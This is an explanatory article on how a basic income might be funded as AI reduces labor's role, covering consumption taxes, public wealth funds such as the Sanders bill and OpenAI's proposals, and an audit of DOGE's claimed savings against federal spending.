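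Data centers are easier to find than tokens, and local governments already tax them. Loudoun County, Virginia, was able to lower taxes on its residents in 2025 partly because it collected so much property tax from data centers. But a special federal tax, like the one Warren wants, would make computing power more expensive to build, and companies could build more of their data centers abroad. Korinek and Lockwood consider such taxes a fallback as long as people do most of the consuming.

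### A tax on spending

Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on a consumption tax, such as a national sales tax, if AI greatly reduced the role of labor. People pay it when they spend, whether the money came from wages, investments or an inheritance. A 25% consumption tax has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth. Unlike a yearly tax on capital, it does not discourage saving.

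Consumer spending is about two-thirds of GDP, so a $36,000 check for every adult would require a tax of roughly 45% on everything people buy. A sales tax usually takes the largest share of income from poor people, but the checks would more than offset that. Someone who buys $20,000 worth of goods would pay $9,000 in tax and receive $36,000. Anyone who bought less than $80,000 worth would receive more than they paid in tax.

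But if stores added the whole tax to their prices, a $36,000 check would buy only what $24,800 buys today. To preserve the check's value, Congress would have to raise both the check and the tax, bringing the tax to about 82%. At that rate, many people would buy things off the books or do more for themselves.

A billionaire who invests almost everything would also pay little tax for now. In theory, he or his heirs would pay it when they spend the money. Korinek and Lockwood consider a more distant future in which AI systems own most of the capital and use much of what they produce for their own purposes, so no person ever spends it. The government would then have to tax the capital itself, taking enough for people to live on while leaving enough for the capital to grow. In their simplest model, the best rate is about 4% a year, a common estimate of how much more people value having something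 now than a year later.

### What has Musk said about taxing the rich?

In October 2021, Senate Democrats proposed taxing billionaires on gains in assets they had not sold. Musk opposed the tax, writing on Twitter, now X, that the government would eventually run out of other people's money and then come for everyone else's. The following month he wrote that he received no cash salary or bonus and could pay taxes only by selling stock. He asked his followers whether he should sell 10% of his Tesla shares, and most said yes.

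That December he wrote that he would pay more than $11 billion in taxes for the year. Much of the bill came from using stock options that were about to expire, because the tax code treats options as pay when an executive uses them. Split among today's 270 million adults, the total would have come to about $41 each. When a billionaire owes taxes depends heavily on when he sells shares or uses his options.

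Musk gave a more considered argument at a Wall Street Journal event the same month. He said it makes no sense to take the job of investing away from people who are good at it and give it to the government, which does it badly. If his companies can build the robots that make everything cheap, leaving him the money might do more for poor people than taxing it.

His argument is stronger against the government running companies than against funding checks. With checks, individuals decide how to spend the money, and when Musk sells shares to pay a tax, the factories keep running with slightly different owners. Still, if recipients spend money that someone else would have invested, the country builds fewer factories and robots. How much that matters depends on whether Musk would have invested the money unusually well.

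By July 2026 Musk sounded more relaxed about paying trillions in tax, but he did not tell The Economist that he would support a new tax on wealth or on gains from unsold assets.

### Should Congress wait?

Bunn and Muresiano would keep the present tax system because forecasts about AI and jobs are still speculative. They say workers and owners have kept roughly stable shares of income over the past century despite many labor-saving inventions. If AI does make investors rich, existing taxes on profits, property and capital gains will bring in more money, although investors will owe no capital gains tax on assets they hold until they die.

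They also object to a special fund for workers displaced by AI. The federal program for people who lose their jobs to foreign trade has reached few eligible workers, partly because it is hard to prove why someone lost a job. A universal check would avoid that problem.

Casar would rather prepare for a jobs crisis that never comes than be caught unprepared. Matthew Weinzierl, an economist at Harvard Business School, notes that major changes in public finance have sometimes come only after the economy had shifted. In his *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (Weinzierl, 2025), he compares the possible effect of advanced AI to the changes that led to the modern income tax and the welfare state.

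Congress could compromise by passing a tax now that takes effect only if labor's share falls below a set level. OpenAI has proposed a similar trigger for benefits, which would expand automatically when job losses reach a threshold. If the Tax Foundation is right, the tax would cost nothing. It would also be easier to pass now, before AI owners have even more money to spend on defeating it.

### How much could the taxes raise together?

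The estimates below are generous because they assume nobody changes their behavior to avoid the taxes. The estimate for the AI tax also assumes $3 trillion in industry revenue.

| Tax | Extra revenue per year | Per adult | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the corporate tax | $310 billion | $1,150 | Companies can deduct investment or move profits abroad |
| Tax gains and dividends like wages | $190 billion | $700 | Owners can avoid selling |
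| Tax billionaire wealth at 5% a year | $500 billion | $1,850 | Assets are hard to value and courts may block it |
| Tax AI revenue at 10% | $300 billion | $1,100 | Businesses pay more to use AI |
| Total | $1.3 trillion | $4,800 | The taxes overlap |

The total would cover 40% of the gross cost of a $12,000 basic income, but only 13% of the gross cost of $36,000 payments. The real total would be smaller, because a higher tax on profits would lower share prices and leave less wealth to tax.

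Taxes on AI companies and their owners would cover more of the cost if the government also taxed the checks back from people with other income. On paper, they could cover the $784 billion net cost of Widerquist and Rossbach's poverty-level plan, as long as households also paid the plan's extra 50% tax. A $36,000 version would cost at least $4 trillion net, about three times what the taxes on AI companies and their owners would raise.

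A much larger economy would make the checks easier to fund. Income other than employee pay is now about $16 trillion a year, and giving every adult $36,000 would take about 60% of it. If AI doubled the size of the economy and labor's share fell to 35%, the checks would take 23% of this income. If the economy grew to five times its current size and labor's share fell to 20%, they would take 7.5%, about the combined state and local sales tax rate in many cities. Owners could pay that and still be far richer than they are today.

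## Could public shares in AI companies pay for it?

Public shares in AI companies could pay for part of a basic income, but not for a high income unless the companies became many times more valuable. At June 2026 prices, a half stake in the leading American AI companies could pay each adult about $1,000 a year. Paying every adult $12,000 a year would require a fund of about $81 trillion, nearly six times the total value of those companies.

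### How a public wealth fund works

A public wealth fund holds shares or other assets for the state and can pay the returns to citizens. Alaska built its fund from oil revenue. A government without spare oil money can buy shares with taxes or borrowed money, accept them as gifts, or require companies to hand them over. Borrowing does little for citizens at first. If the Treasury pays 4% interest on the loan and the fund pays out 4% a year, the interest uses up the whole payout.

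How much a fund can pay depends on what it earns after inflation. Suppose a $100 billion fund earns 7% in a year when prices rise by 3%. It can pay out about $4 billion and keep the other $3 billion, so its assets still buy as much as before. If it pays out all $7 billion every year, the fund stays at $100 billion while prices rise, and after 24 years the payments buy half as much.

Alaska distributes money from its fund to its citizens, while Norway uses its fund to provide public services, as Trammell and Ho note in *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do all the work people do. Alaskans can spend the dividend on anything, including rent. Norwegians benefit through services such as schools and hospitals, and hospital care may be worth more than a dividend to someone who is ill. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, the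 OpenAI Foundation names both funds as models to study.

Alaska's dividend was $3,284 per person in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that would create a national fund. Alaska's fund holds more than $89 billion, or about $120,000 per resident. A 4% payout would be about $4,800 each. The 2025 dividend was much smaller because the legislature spends most of the fund's payout on state government.

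### The Sanders bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the bill on June 18, 2026. Its sovereign wealth fund, another name for a public wealth fund, would get its assets from a one-time tax that AI companies pay in stock. The tax would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, the chips and equipment inside them, advanced robots or large AI models.

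Each company would issue enough new shares to give the public half of its stock. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 and hand them to the Treasury. The stake of someone who owned 10 of the original shares would fall from 10% to 5%. Because the company would have the same computers and customers as before, each old share would be worth about half as much, so the existing shareholders would pay the tax.

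Digital Today reports that the investor Mark Cuban questions how much a stake would help taxpayers when AI companies will need to raise more money. Selling new shares normally shrinks existing shareholders' percentages. The bill deals with this by making companies give the public a matching share for every new one they issue, including those for employees.

That protection would make raising money expensive. Suppose a company worth $200 billion raises $20 billion from investors. It is now worth $220 billion, and the public's half has grown from $100 billion to $110 billion, though the public invested nothing. The earlier private shareholders lose that $10 billion.

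Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from AI. Google, for example, would probably have to split its AI models and data centers from its search engine, which relies on them.

A seven-member commission in the Treasury would manage the fund. The president would choose the members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party, and none could own shares in the companies. The commission would vote the public's shares and put representatives on company boards.

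Those representatives would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when doing so conflicted with a company's financial interests. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator says Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". That power might be worth having, but using it could reduce the dividends, and the fund could pay for a high income only if the companies grew very fast.

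Each year, Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value, less running costs, on direct payments, health care, education or housing. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would start at $7 trillion and could pay everyone, including children, more than $1,000 a year. Payments of that size would leave nothing for health care, education or housing.

It is also unclear where the cash would come from. A 5% payout from $7 trillion is $350 billion, and under the bill, payouts must not require the fund to sell its shares. To cover that through dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, since private shareholders would receive the other half. Fortune (2026) describes AI companies as "high-growth and cash-hungry", so dividends on that scale are unlikely soon.

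Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. By mid-August it had one sponsor and was before the Senate Finance Committee, according to BillTrack50. Democrats have since won both houses, but the bill will expire with the current Congress in January. Sanders would have to reintroduce it, and Trump could veto it.

### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund two months earlier in its paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The fund would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", according to a passage Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. It could invest in both AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and send the returns directly to citizens. Investing in both would help if the businesses using AI earned more from it than its developers did.

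The paper does not say who would contribute to the fund, leaving policymakers and AI companies to work out together "how to best seed the Fund". It also suggests taxes on capital gains, corporate income, AI-driven returns and automated labor (quoted in Fortune, 2026), but the revenue would not necessarily go to the fund. The Decoder reports that OpenAI wants the taxes to keep programs such as Social Security and health care funded.

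OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page accompanying the paper. In August it announced $1 million in grants for 14 outside projects, according to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). One project will compare social wealth funds with employee ownership and other ways of spreading ownership, and the results are due in 2027.

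Altman, who now prefers ownership to cash payments, has been more specific about who would contribute. Gardels quotes Altman's earlier proposal to tax large companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. If companies issued new shares to pay the tax, the public would own about 22% of each company after ten years and half after about 28 years.

In early June 2026, Altman told Sanders that he supported public ownership but not a 50% stake, according to Fortune (2026). By July he was suggesting that each leading AI company give the government a 5% stake, according to Moon (2026). Talks with the Trump administration had centered on voluntary gifts of shares, which might be used to pay dividends to all households, Fortune (2026) reports. Existing shareholders would pay under any of these plans, but a 5% gift would cost them a tenth as much as Sanders's tax.

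### How large would the fund have to be?

A fund that pays out 4% of its value a year needs $25 for every dollar it pays annually. Paying $12,000 a year to each of 270 million adults costs $3.24 trillion a year, so the fund would need $81 trillion, or $300,000 per adult. The world's 100 major sovereign wealth funds together hold just over $15 trillion, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

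If half the combined value of the companies covered by the bill was $7 trillion in June, their total value was about $14 trillion. The first table compares that total with the fund needed for each payment.

| Payment per adult | Fund needed at a 4% payout | Compared with the AI companies' value |
|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | $81 trillion | 6 times |
| $36,000 | $243 trillion | 17 times |
| $62,400 | $421 trillion | 30 times |

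The second table shows what the public would get from stakes of different sizes.

| Public stake | Value | Payout at 4% | Per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.7 trillion | $28 billion | $100 |
| 50% | $7 trillion | $280 billion | $1,040 |
| 100% | $14 trillion | $560 billion | $2,070 |

Even if the government took every share in these companies, it could pay each adult only about $170 a month. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, Prospect points out, so the payout from a 50% stake would replace little more than 2% of their wages.

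The fund could grow with the value of AI companies. Amodei can imagine them being worth about $30 trillion, and a fund holding half of that would pay each adult about $2,200 a year. If their value rose tenfold, in line with Musk's forecast for the whole economy over ten years, a half share would pay about $10,400. That is close to a $12,000 basic income, and the government would not have to create money or raise taxes every year to fund it.

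But in an economy ten times as large, $10,400 would be less than 1% of GDP per adult, the same share as $1,040 is today. The public's share of national income would rise only if AI companies grew faster than the economy.

Congress would also have to choose between paying people now and letting the fund grow. If the shares returned 10% a year after inflation, a $7 trillion fund that paid out nothing would take about 26 years to reach $81 trillion. If it paid out 4% a year, it would take about 42 years.

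### Could people receive computing power instead?

Altman has also suggested giving people computing power, an idea he calls universal basic compute. Each person would get a share of the capacity that runs an advanced AI model and could use it, sell it or donate it to medical research. Someone starting a business could use their share without first having to earn the money for it.

A tenant would have to sell her computing power to pay the rent, because her landlord wants dollars. The main buyers would be businesses, and the price would fall if millions of people sold at once, and also as chips and models improved. An allotment that sells for $1,000 a month this year might sell for $500 next year, while her rent stays the same. To protect her income, the allotment would have to grow enough to offset the falling price.

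What customers will pay for AI would limit the total value. If the industry took in $3 trillion a year, as Amodei can imagine, and people received a third of its capacity, which they could sell, each adult would get about $3,700 a year before any fall in price. Someone would still have to pay for the plan, because either AI companies would give up that revenue or the government would have to buy the capacity from them.

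### Vance's stake or Musk's check?

Vice President JD Vance defended public stakes in AI companies in June 2026 on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*. He said Trump supported giving the American people a stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Vance argued that the rich becoming much richer, rather than mass joblessness, was the main danger of the industrial revolution, and that it led to fascism and communism in Europe.

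Vance prefers "pre-distribution", which would give ordinary people bargaining power before the gains are divided. He opposes taxing the rich to hand out cash because he thinks this makes poor people subservient to the rich. He did not endorse Sanders's 50% figure.

American Bazaar quotes Musk's reply on X that it would be better for the Treasury to send people money. Digital Today reports that he meant this as an alternative to the government holding stakes in AI companies. Sanders's bill, introduced that same month, had listed Musk among the industry leaders who support an AI wealth fund. It cited his April post calling for checks, but that post did not mention a fund.

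Musk's checks could reach people much sooner than payouts from a public fund. The Treasury could send them as soon as Congress approved the money, while a fund might wait years for AI companies to pay dividends. The checks could also be larger, and Musk's plan would not put government representatives on company boards.

But a stake gives the public a claim on profits. If the public owns half of an AI company that earns $100 billion in profit, $50 billion of it belongs to the public. Under Musk's plan, the owners keep their shares and profits, and he does not say who would pay for the checks. If the new money raised prices, people with wages and savings would pay. Musk would keep his whole stake in SpaceX, while Sanders's tax would take half of the company's AI business.

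Trammell and Ho describe a common worry that a basic income would be fragile once people's work was no longer worth much. Workers today can strike, but people living on checks would depend on the government's willingness to keep paying. Shares would also give them some control over the machines. Trammell and Ho caution against too much pessimism, though, because rich countries already pay large sums to elderly and disabled people whose labor employers don't value highly.

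A public fund would also leave people dependent on politicians. Under Sanders's bill, Congress would decide each year how much of the payout to send to people. Trammell and Ho discuss another option, universal basic capital, in which people own the shares and receive the dividends directly. The government might still have to stop them from selling the shares, since someone who sold to pay an urgent bill would lose the income for good.

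### What happens when the market falls?

Futurism objects that OpenAI's fund would tie the public's wellbeing to the "boom-and-bust cycles of the tech industry". Tech Policy Press likens it to enrolling every citizen in an AI mutual fund. If AI shares fell by 35%, about as far as SpaceX stock fell from its June peak, Sanders's $1,000 payment would drop to about $650 within a year or so, because his bill bases each payout on the fund's average value over a single year. A five-year average would limit the first year's cut to about 7%, because it would still include four years from before the fall.

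Sanders's office says the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses. Taxpayers would not have bought the shares, so they would not lose money they had put in. But families would still lose part of their income, perhaps in the same recession that cost them their jobs.

The fund could still work as a kind of insurance. If AI replaces most workers and makes its owners rich, the shares will be worth most when people need the payments most. If AI does less than expected, the shares will be worth less, but more people will still have wages. The insurance fails if AI replaces workers without making much profit, for example because competition drives down the price of AI. OpenAI's broader fund would offer some protection against this, since it could also own companies that benefit from cheap AI.

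### Can the government own companies that it regulates?

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the government cannot regulate AI companies neutrally if it owns part of them. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* quotes a post in which DeHaven writes that the government also buys from these companies, taxes them and investigates them. Suppose a safety agency wants to delay a risky new model, and the delay would cut the value of a $1 trillion company by 10%. A public fund with a 50% stake would lose $50 billion. Officials might hesitate to order the delay, especially if voters expected a dividend that year.

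Prospect suggests that AI companies may see a public fund as a way to fend off regulation, "maybe even as a bribe". Nusca (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also opposes the stakes and called the proposal a "stupidity tax".

Having one owner could also weaken competition. The American Action Forum notes that the Clayton Act of 1914 bars people from serving as directors of two competing companies, while Sanders's commission would have representatives across the industry, all with the same goals. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors, but the Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban.

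The government could hold shares without voting rights, which would reduce these conflicts but also remove the control Sanders wants. It already faces similar conflicts with the chipmaker Intel. The government owns 10% of Intel and is its largest shareholder, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. It acquired the stake with leftover subsidy money, so Congress did not have to approve new spending.

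### What would existing shareholders lose?

Sanders's tax would transfer about $7 trillion from existing shareholders to the public. DeHaven objects that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled, while AI companies belong to private investors. Sanders argues in the bill that AI is a public resource too, because companies trained it on humanity's books, art, code and conversations. That is a reasonable argument for a public share in AI models, but a weaker one for taking half of a company that makes chips or robots.

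Rich people would bear most of the loss, since the top 10% of Americans own 93% of all shares, according to Gardels. But employees paid partly in stock and workers whose pension funds own the shares would also lose.

The larger risk is to future investment. A startup would owe half its stock as soon as its AI sales passed $200 million a year, so its backers would need it to become twice as valuable to earn the same return. Some would put their money elsewhere. Critics told The Center Square that the tax would push AI companies offshore. The bill would still tax many companies that moved their headquarters abroad but kept their managers and much of their business in the United States, but it could not stop founders from starting new companies in other countries. Altman's 5% gift would discourage founders much less, but it would pay each adult only about $100 a year.

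## What did DOGE promise to cut, and what did it save?

Musk first promised to cut at least $2 trillion from the federal budget. DOGE eventually claimed about $215 billion in savings, and Congress's auditors could confirm little of what they examined. Federal spending rose in both fiscal years in which DOGE operated. A cut of $2 trillion a year could have funded payments of about $7,400 a year to every adult, while the $215 billion would have funded a single payment of about $800 each.

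### How the target shrank

| Date | Occasion | Musk's figure | Share of fiscal 2024 spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 27, 2024 | Trump rally at Madison Square Garden, New York | At least $2 trillion | 30% |
| January 8, 2025 | Interview with Mark Penn on X | $2 trillion at best, with a good chance of $1 trillion | 15% to 30% |
| March 27, 2025 | Fox News interview with Bret Baier | $1 trillion | 15% |
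| April 10, 2025 | Cabinet meeting | $150 billion | 2% |

Musk first gave a figure nine days before the election, when the financier Howard Lutnick asked him on stage how much he could "rip out of" the budget. Musk answered, "I think we can do at least $2 trillion," NDTV reports. In January he told Penn, who runs the marketing company Stagwell, that $2 trillion was the "best-case outcome" and that aiming for it gave DOGE a good shot at $1 trillion (Pringle, 2025, *Elon Musk says DOGE's $2 trillion target for federal spending cuts*).

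By March, Musk was leading DOGE as a special government employee, which limited him to 130 days of work. He told Bret Baier that he would finish most of the work needed to reduce the deficit by $1 trillion in that time. In the interview, transcribed by Rev as *Musk and DOGE on Bret Baier*, he also gave a goal of cutting $4 billion of waste and fraud a day. At that rate, the cuts would total $520 billion after 130 days, about half of the $1 trillion.

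Two weeks later he told Trump and the Cabinet that he expected to save $150 billion in fiscal 2026, Fortune (2025) reported. That was 7.5% of the original target.

Musk had a serious argument for large cuts. He told Penn that officials spend other people's money, that the government's checks never bounce, and that agencies rush to use up their budgets at the end of the year so they won't get less the next year. IBTimes' *Elon Musk Claims $2 Trillion In Budget Savings At Trump Rally* (2024) reports that he told the rally all government spending is a form of taxation, because people pay for it either directly or through inflation. Free Malaysia Today's *Musk says he will finish most of US$1 trillion federal cost cuts* (2025) reports that in the March interview he was confident a 15% cut would not affect any critical service.

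Musk could also point to Twitter, which kept running after he bought it in 2022 and cut most of its staff. But a technology company spends much of its money on staff and suppliers, while the federal government spends most of its budget on benefits, health care and interest.

### Why was $2 trillion out of reach?

Five items made up 70% of federal spending in fiscal 2024, the last full year before DOGE, according to CBO.

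| Item | Spending in fiscal 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security | $1,448 billion | 21% |
| Interest on the debt | $949 billion | 14% |
| Medicare | $870 billion | 13% |
| Military | $826 billion | 12% |
| Medicaid | $618 billion | 9% |
| Everything else | $2,024 billion | 30% |

If Musk had left those five alone, a $2 trillion cut would have taken 99% of the rest of the budget, and a $1 trillion cut would have taken half. That remainder includes $325 billion for veterans, $199 billion in tax credits that go largely to low-paid workers and families, and the Department of Agriculture's budget, which pays for food stamps.

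DOGE could not cut much from the five large items on its own. Congress sets the formulas for Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid, and Trump had promised to protect Social Security and Medicare. The government cannot skip its interest payments without defaulting. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Wants $2 Trillion Cut From US Budget. That Would Be Tough* (2024) pointed out the day after the rally that the target was larger than the annual cost of running every federal agency, including defense.

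The government commits about $2 trillion a year to contracts and grants, which officials can cancel more easily than pensions. But some of that money funds the protected items, so not all of it could be cut to meet the target. Medicaid accounts for about half of all grant money, because the federal government pays its share to the states as grants. The military awards many of the largest contracts.

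### What did DOGE cut?

DOGE mainly sent small teams into agencies to find contracts, grants, leases and jobs to cut. A February 2025 executive order required agencies to review their spending with these teams. The agencies then carried out the cuts, so it is not always clear what DOGE did and what the rest of the administration did.

The deepest cuts were to foreign aid. DOGE listed 3,506 canceled contracts at the US Agency for International Development (USAID), and the administration then dismantled the agency and moved what was left into the State Department. USAID had managed roughly $40 billion a year, well under 1% of the federal budget, so even closing it completely could reduce the deficit only slightly.

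When an agency cancels an award, it can often spend the money on something else unless Congress takes it back, so canceling does not necessarily return the money to taxpayers. Congress took back about $9 billion in July 2025, mostly from foreign aid and the rest from public broadcasting. That equals about 4% of the savings DOGE claimed.

The staff cuts were large, but federal payroll is a small part of the budget. Fortune (2026) reports a libertarian think tank's estimate that cutting the workforce by 10% would save only about $40 billion. That implies a payroll of about $400 billion, or 6% of federal spending. Dismissing every civilian employee would therefore save far less than Musk's $1 trillion.

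Layoffs also cost money at first. Max Stier, head of the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works to improve the civil service, estimated in April 2025 that firing people, rehiring some of them and paying others to stay home would cost about $135 billion. Savings of $40 billion a year would take more than three years to cover that. Both figures are rough, and agencies lose some of the savings when they hire contractors to do the same work.

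### The safety net and the 2025 budget law

The cuts DOGE promoted affected the agency that pays Social Security pensions but did not reduce anyone's pension. In February 2025 the Social Security Administration announced a plan to shrink from about 57,000 employees to 50,000. Even if each of those 7,000 employees had cost $150,000 a year, cutting their jobs would save about $1 billion a year, less than 0.1% of what the agency pays in benefits. With fewer staff, the agency may take longer to decide disability claims or correct missing payments, and some of the people waiting have no other income.

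Public health programs also lost money. Officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention cut work from contracts that supported newborn screening and early warning of epidemics, but later extended both contracts.

Congress made much larger cuts to the safety net in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget law Trump signed on July 4, 2025. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the law would reduce federal spending over ten years by more than $900 billion on Medicaid and nearly $190 billion on food stamps. DOGE's savings do not include these cuts.

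The law also cut taxes by far more than it cut spending. CBO expected it to add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years, and Musk attacked it for this reason. He said in May 2025 that the bill undermined DOGE's work, and in June, after leaving the government, he urged Americans to get Congress to vote it down. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Trump that month that Musk had called cutting spending "an uphill battle" and thought the bill would make matters worse.

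Trump replied that Musk was upset because the bill ended electric car tax credits, which helped Tesla's sales. Musk said Congress could end those credits if it also removed wasteful spending from the bill. He objected that the bill spent too much, and did not oppose it for cutting Medicaid or food stamps.

CBO estimated in its February 2026 outlook that the law, higher tariffs and immigration policy would together increase deficits by a smaller amount, $1.4 trillion from 2026 to 2035, according to Newsday. The tariffs lowered that total, but the government has since had to refund many of them.

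### The audit of DOGE's savings

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, spent more than a year examining the Wall of Receipts, the web page where DOGE listed its savings. Two Democratic senators, Gary Peters and Richard Blumenthal, had asked for the audit. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026), published on August 6, covers the contracts, grants and leases on the page as of July 7.

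| Category | Number listed | Claimed savings | What GAO found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 13,440 | $61.0 billion | Agencies took no termination action on contracts that account for $27.4 billion |
| Grants | 15,887 | $49.2 billion | GAO could not verify how DOGE calculated 96% of the savings |
| Leases | 264 | $113 million | The savings listed for each lease add up to only $53.5 million |
| Total | 29,591 | $110.3 billion | |

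The auditors matched DOGE's entries to government databases and tried to reproduce its figures. They also chose 31 contracts and 12 grants to examine closely, and reviewed all 264 leases. DOGE did not answer their questions, and because USAID didn't either, they could examine only 21 of the 31 contracts in detail.

The audit did not cover the other $105 billion of the $215 billion DOGE claimed to have saved. DOGE attributed those savings to staff cuts, asset sales, lower interest costs, fewer fraudulent payments and lighter regulation, among other things. Some of that money may never have been federal spending, since lighter regulation mostly saves businesses money.

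#### Contracts

DOGE's stated formula was:

savings = the most the government could spend under the contract − the amount it has committed so far

Suppose an agency has committed $30 million under a contract that allows it to buy up to $100 million of software services. If it cancels the contract, the formula gives savings of $70 million, even if the agency would have bought only another $10 million. The formula also leaves out the cost of settling with the contractor.

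For example, a contract for COVID-19 testing support had an upper limit of $1.14 billion, but the government committed only $54 million to it, all in 2022. The formula would have put the savings at more than $1 billion. DOGE claimed no savings from this contract, although the government recovered $50 million from it.

DOGE used its formula for only $16.8 billion of the $61 billion in contract savings. Another $12.7 billion matched reductions in the contracts' upper limits or in the money committed. GAO could not work out how DOGE had calculated $24.3 billion, and it could not identify the contracts behind the remaining $7.2 billion.

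DOGE listed every contract as terminated, but the procurement records tell a different story.

| Status in government records, April 2026 | Claimed savings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully or partly terminated | About $26.4 billion | 43% |
| No termination action | $27.4 billion | 45% |
| GAO could not identify the contract | $7.2 billion | 12% |

The $27.4 billion is probably somewhat too high. USAID lost so many employees that nobody updated the records for several thousand of its contracts. Without USAID's contracts, the figure is about $24 billion. An agency can also save money without ending a contract, for example by removing some of the work.

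DOGE claimed to have saved more than $1.7 billion on a Defense Department contract for computer support at more than 700 military medical facilities, but the actual savings were zero. After defense officials met with DOGE to explain what the contract was for, DOGE agreed to leave it alone. The department did not end the contract, shrink it or take back any money, yet DOGE kept the $1.7 billion on its page. That entry makes up almost 3% of all the contract savings DOGE claimed.

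DOGE claimed $7.5 billion in savings on the 21 contracts GAO examined in detail. Agencies released $77.8 million of the money they had committed to these contracts, about 1% of the claim. Most of that came from the COVID-19 contract, for which DOGE claimed nothing. Agencies released only about $28 million from the contracts where DOGE claimed savings.

Counting only released money is a strict test of savings, because it leaves out spending that an agency avoids later. The Air Force lowered the upper limits on three of the 21 contracts by about $5.3 billion. If it never needs that money, DOGE will have been right about most of the $7.5 billion. But an Air Force official told GAO that the limit on the largest contract could go back up, and probably would if the work was critical. GAO chose mainly contracts with very large claimed savings, so its results may not apply to the other 13,000 or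 so.

Some cuts moved the work to a new contract. DOGE claimed $28 million in savings after the Air Force removed work from a contract for modernizing financial systems. The Air Force later gave the same company a $27.4 million contract for the same work, without asking for competing bids.

#### Grants and leases

DOGE's formula needs the total value of each award, but the government's public database does not list a total value for grants. GAO tried three other formulas, which matched DOGE's figures for 2,334 grants, worth $1.9 billion in claimed savings. GAO could not tell how DOGE had reached its figures for the other 13,553 grants, worth $47.3 billion in claimed savings. More than half of the claimed savings came from grants that GAO could not find in the database because DOGE had left out the links.

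GAO could check the leases properly because another agency keeps detailed records of them. DOGE claimed $113 million in savings from ending them. After GAO corrected the addition, left out leases that officials were already ending before DOGE existed, and removed other errors, $31.8 million remained. That figure does not subtract moving costs or penalties for leaving early. In one case, officials changed their minds about ending a lease, but the landlord refused to restore the old terms, and the new lease costs over $1.5 million more a year.

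### Unverified savings can still be real

A savings figure can be accurate even if nobody can verify it. If an agency cancels a $5 million research grant after paying out $2 million, the government has probably saved up to $3 million, minus the cost of closing the project, even if DOGE published no calculation. GAO writes that it cannot tell from the data whether the reported savings on contracts and grants are too high or too low overall.

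Some press accounts went further than GAO did. ABC News' *DOGE's claim of $110B in savings was vastly inflated* (2026) attributes its headline's claim to GAO. The auditors found that DOGE had greatly overstated its lease savings, but leases are only about 0.1% of the $110 billion. They also found large contract savings with no apparent basis. For most of the total, they concluded only that DOGE had not supplied enough evidence.

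In 2025 Harrison Fields, then the White House's principal deputy press secretary, defended the figures. He said that DOGE had produced "historic savings" and that agency procurement officials had helped check the numbers carefully, according to a news report quoted by thejackpot.blog. DOGE also said that its page listed only part of its savings. Both statements could be true of some savings, but DOGE should have to prove its own claims, and it did not give the auditors the records it had that would have settled the matter.

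### Did federal spending fall?

Federal spending grew by about $660 billion between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026, roughly three times everything DOGE says it saved.

| Fiscal year | Federal spending | Change from the year before | DOGE's $215 billion as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $6.74 trillion | +$600 billion | 3.2% |
| 2025 | $7.01 trillion | +$275 billion | 3.1% |
| 2026 | $7.40 trillion | +$386 billion | 2.9% |

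The last column makes DOGE's savings look larger relative to spending than they were. It compares a single year's spending with all the savings DOGE claimed over its whole existence, some of which would arrive over many years.

Total spending grew more slowly in 2025, after DOGE arrived, than in 2024. The 2024 increase was unusually large because the Department of Education's recorded spending rose by $309 billion, mostly because of changes in the estimated cost of student loans. Without that department, spending rose by about $290 billion in 2024 and about $510 billion in 2025.

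The same department's recorded spending fell by $233 billion in 2025, mostly for reasons other than DOGE's cuts. CBO attributes $131 billion of the drop to changes that Congress made to student loans in the budget law. The government had to count their effect on all future loan payments in that one year. Another $56 billion came from a smaller increase in the estimated cost of old loans, and $42 billion from lower spending by a pandemic relief fund. That leaves about $4 billion for everything else, including anything DOGE cut.

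In 2025, spending on Social Security, Medicare, Medicaid and interest on the debt, which DOGE could hardly cut, grew by $328 billion after adjusting for the timing of payments. That was more than the whole increase in federal spending. In 2026, debt-service costs rose by $144 billion, more than a third of that year's increase in federal spending, according to BNN Bloomberg. Offsetting this growth would have been hard even with very successful cuts to wasteful contracts.

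Spending might have grown more without DOGE, so these totals do not prove that it saved nothing. The deficit fell from $1.82 trillion to $1.78 trillion in 2025, but tariff revenue rose by $118 billion that year, more than enough to account for the drop. In 2026 the deficit grew to $1.99 trillion. Reason, a libertarian magazine that would have welcomed much deeper cuts, had already concluded after the first year, in *After All Those DOGE Cuts, Federal Spending Still Increased by $300 Billion* (2025), that Trump had made no progress toward cutting spending or balancing the budget.

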